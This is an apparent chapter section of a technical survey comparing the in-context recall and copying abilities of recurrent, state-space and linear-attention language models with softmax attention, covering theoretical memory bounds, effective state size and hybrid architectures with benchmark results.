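Copying requires a model to reproduce the whole text, but a similar memory limit applies when the answer is a single token. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, consider questions such as which token followed a given one. Suppose we save a recurrent model's state just before the question, then restart the model from that state with each possible question. If it always answers correctly, the saved state determines all the answers and must have enough bits to encode them. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, cannot help because those steps also come from the saved state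 and the question. For long enough texts, any recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text must therefore fail at this task, although a transformer of constant size can solve it.

Some tasks require recall even though they don't appear to. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. Suppose a graph has two hubs, each other node is connected to one of them, and a final edge connects two of these other nodes. That edge joins the two halves into a tree if its nodes belong to different hubs, but creates a loop if they share a hub. A model that reads this edge last has to remember which hub each node belongs to.

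*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the required memory also grows in proportion to the text's length in multi-query associative recall, where the model must return the values of several keys. The proof assumes that the entries of the state are bounded.

These bounds are very loose for current models. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B has 524,288 state entries, or 8.4 million bits at 16 bits each. A random text of 262,144 tokens, the model's native context length, takes 4.1 million bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. The bounds therefore do not rule out a single layer storing the entire context word for word, and they cannot explain why a model fails to recall something from a few hundred tokens.

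### A bound on dimensions

Without a limit on precision, bit counting gives no bound. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) bounds the number of real-valued state dimensions by restricting how the model may update and read its state.

In Arda and colleagues' task, a model predicts a stream of noisy measurements y = xᵀθ + noise and has to estimate the unknown vector θ as it goes. Each token carries one of R keys, and the next y depends on the x that last appeared with the same key, rather than on the latest x. The model therefore has to look up the right x as well as estimate θ. The keys have length proportional to log R, so they overlap. Arda and colleagues add up the model's excess squared error over the best possible predictor. If this total grows in proportion to the number of steps, the model's average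 excess error does not shrink to zero.

For models with a fixed number of layers and a large number of keys R, they prove the following:

| Model | What it takes to catch up |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | impossible at any width or context length |
| SSM whose gates are linear functions of the input, plus a constant | impossible at any width |
| SSM with sigmoid gates in its first layer and fixed transitions after that | total state width of at least about R/log R |
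| Softmax attention | keys and queries of length about log R |

The SSM rows cover scalar decay, one decay per state entry and the delta rule, so the form of the transition matters less in this task than whether its gates are nonlinear. The bound for sigmoid gates is nearly tight, because a construction with 2R state dimensions per head succeeds.

Counting features helps explain the two impossible cases. In these models the current key affects the output only through sums and products, so the output is a polynomial in that key whose degree m does not depend on R. A key of length log R has only about (log R)^m products of m entries, which is far fewer than R when R is large. That leaves too few independent features to tell all the candidates apart. Because m grows quickly with depth, the theorem does not determine at how many keys a particular network will fail. The argument does not apply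 to softmax attention, because the exponential in softmax is not a polynomial of any fixed degree.

Mamba-2 has sigmoid-like gates in every layer, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Arda and colleagues therefore trained two-layer models on a related reward-prediction task. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 means ignoring the history and 1 is the best possible prediction. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the smallest total head width needed to score 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24 for the transformer but grew rapidly for Mamba-2. With 32 keys, a transformer without softmax scored far below the best possible prediction, even though it had nonlinear feed-forward layers.

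SSMs need less memory than attention when position determines which x to use. If the relevant x is always K steps back, a short convolution can fetch it, and the recurrent state only has to hold the estimate of θ. For attention's excess error to grow as slowly as the SSM's, its context must grow with the square root of the number of steps. In a test with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest transformer that reached 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did.

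### Recall in trained models

Multi-query recall became a standard test because simpler tests had missed a weakness. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared attention with gated convolutions, a family of efficient models that predate Mamba. These models could pass recall tests with one question and a small vocabulary, but they predicted real text less well than attention. About 82 percent of the gap came from tokens that complete a rare word pair seen earlier in the same text, though these tokens make up only 6.4 percent of the data. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

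The multi-query test reproduced this gap. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and texts of 64 to 512 tokens, two-layer attention models solved the task at a width of 64 for every length. Gated convolutions exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the text.

The 2024 paper by the same group varied the state size. The researchers trained models on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs and tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. At equal state size, Mamba did best among the existing recurrent models, so the update rule matters as well as the size. The group's own design, Based, did better still by combining linear attention with softmax attention over a short window, typically the last 64 tokens.

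Average loss reflects little of this difference. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 7.26 for a transformer, 7.43 for Based and 7.48 for Mamba. On a test of extracting facts from Food and Drug Administration documents, the transformer scored 73.2 percent, Based 24.4 percent and Mamba 12.9 percent.

Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap between Mamba and Pythia transformers trained on the same data. The models read a phone book and had to return one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet 70 ten-digit numbers take only about 2,300 bits, less than one hundredth of what a single 128 × 128 state can hold at 16 bits, so the size of the state cannot explain this failure. The Mamba models apparently never learned to write the entries in a form they could look up later.

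Learning to copy was also much harder for recurrent models. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, the longest of which take about 1,400 bits to store. Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers to learn the task.

### Beyond the training length

A recurrent model can keep running past the longest text it saw in training because its state never grows, but that state may not stay useful. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, all of them eventually learned the task. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and of an LSTM, a conventional recurrent network, fell to zero almost immediately. The longest test strings had 1,000 letters and take only about 4,700 bits to store, so here too the models had enough room in their state. They had learned a way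 of storing strings that worked only for the lengths in training.

The transformers declined more gradually, but their performance depended on how they encoded position. Those with rotary embeddings did much worse on long strings than those with no position encoding. A transformer in which some heads attend to only the last few tokens, while others attend to everything, copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. It seems to find where the last few tokens occurred before and copy what came next, since its accuracy dropped when a string contained the same run of five or more tokens twice.

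Another experiment in the same paper shows when a model with a fixed-size state can generalise to longer texts. The model has to find a short sequence in a text and return the tokens that follow it. If the sequence comes after the text, the model has to store the whole text, and recurrent models trained on texts of up to 30 tokens did poorly on longer ones. If the sequence comes first, the model can store it and discard whatever does not match. In this setting, the recurrent models generalised perfectly and outperformed some of the transformers.

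### How much of the state a model uses

Two models with states of the same size may use very different amounts of them. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) measures this use with the implicit attention matrix. The block that links all inputs before step i to the outputs from step i onwards has a rank no larger than the state size N, as the section on duality showed. The effective state size is the actual rank of this block. For example, if a Mamba-2 head wrote every token under the same key, the block would have rank 1, and one number per channel could replace the 128 that the head stores.

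In a trained model, hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so Parnichkun and colleagues mostly use a smoother count. They divide the singular values by their sum and take the exponential of the resulting distribution's entropy. Two equal values give a count of 2, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The measure also works for softmax attention.

For a matrix that does not depend on the input, the rank equals the smallest state size a recurrence needs. For models like Mamba, whose matrix does depend on the input, the rank is only a lower bound, because a recurrence with a state that small might have to depend on future tokens.

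Parnichkun and colleagues trained small models with many state sizes on multi-query recall. Effective state size per stored pair predicted accuracy much better than nominal size did. It also distinguished two kinds of failure. Some models with a state size of 8 used nearly all of it and needed a larger state. Others had unused capacity, but their effective size did not grow during training. With 128 pairs, the second failure occurred in gated linear attention and a variant with fixed decay, but not in plain linear attention.

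A model that uses more of its state does not always perform better. The researchers measured effective state size in billion-parameter language models at the markers between unrelated texts, where a model should drop old content. It fell most clearly in softmax attention, then in gated linear attention, then in the variant with fixed decay. It did not fall in plain linear attention, which had used its state most fully in the recall tests. Perplexity on tokens that require recall followed the same order, although overall perplexity was similar for the first three. This fits the idea that a model has to clear its memory to use it well, but four models that also differ in other ways are weak evidence.

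### A recall gain that did not lower the loss

In *Zoology*, better recall was associated with lower loss. Rochau's experiments in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* did not show the same link. His recall task has keys of several tokens and values of varying length. Some keys are prefixes of longer keys, so a model has to work out where a key ends before it can answer.

He tested two new designs on this task. HybridMamba combines Mamba-1's separate decay rates with Mamba-3's rotations and two-token writes. SSD-MIMO writes several independent values, instead of one, into the same state vector and reads several back out.

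Both designs beat Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 at the hardest of three difficulty levels, and SSD-MIMO did best there with two or four values per state vector. But the successful versions also had extra gates or different rotation angles, and Rochau did not isolate the effect of each change.

In language models of about 500 million parameters, both designs had lower loss than Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 after two billion tokens. But sending more values into each state vector did not lower the loss, and the multi-input version of Mamba-3 remained the best. Each model was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Ordinary text may also rarely contain keys as ambiguous as those in the test.

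### Adding softmax layers

A capacity limit for one head or layer does not carry over to a whole model. Suppose token vectors have 4,096 entries and a layer has 32 heads with keys of length 128. Each head can read its own 128 entries of the token vector, so the layer can store 4,096 pairs under orthogonal keys, compared with 128 for one head. Earlier layers can also compress or rearrange what later layers have to store. A limit based on the number of bits in the state still holds if it counts the states of every layer. But a single full softmax layer makes the total state grow with the text, so a bound based on a fixed-size state no longer applies.

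Wen and colleagues prove that adding one softmax layer to the end of a simple recurrent network is enough to solve their recall tasks. With chain of thought, the combined model can run any polynomial-time algorithm. Both proofs construct the weights explicitly, so training may not find them.

Experiments suggest that a few softmax layers can greatly improve recall. In *Zoology*, adding three attention layers to a gated convolution model of about 350 million parameters lowered its perplexity on recall tokens from 5.98 to 1.95, slightly below a transformer's 1.98. Applying attention at random positions did not help (6.17), but applying it only at tokens that had occurred before lowered perplexity to 2.35, so most of the improvement came from looking up repeated tokens.

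Wen and colleagues compared a transformer with two models distilled from that transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers. The models answered questions using two relevant paragraphs mixed in with up to six others. As the number of paragraphs grew, Mamba's accuracy fell most sharply, and the hybrid did significantly better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models stayed stable, so the extra text alone did not cause the decline.

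In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six types of recurrent layer to find out how many softmax layers a hybrid needs. The table gives average scores for the four types with meaningful recall on RULER, a set of recall tests where 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.423. GLA is the original gated linear attention, and HGRN2 is another form of it.

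| Recurrent layers per softmax layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax layers | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.203 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.288 | 0.368 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.434 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.397 |

On average, one softmax layer per 24 recurrent layers closed about half of the gap to the transformer, and one per six closed about 80 percent. Average scores on ordinary language benchmarks stayed between 0.472 and 0.480 at every ratio, so a designer using only those benchmarks would have little reason to add softmax layers.

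The recurrent layers still matter in a hybrid. With one softmax layer for every three recurrent ones, GLA scored 0.332, lower than Gated DeltaNet with no softmax layers. Individual scores are noisy, though. For example, DeltaNet did better with one softmax layer per 24 than with one per 12 or one per six.

The Qwen and Kimi models described earlier use about three recurrent layers for each softmax layer, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues recommend. But their ablation only covered models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens of context, and Qwen3.5-9B's native context is 128 times as long.
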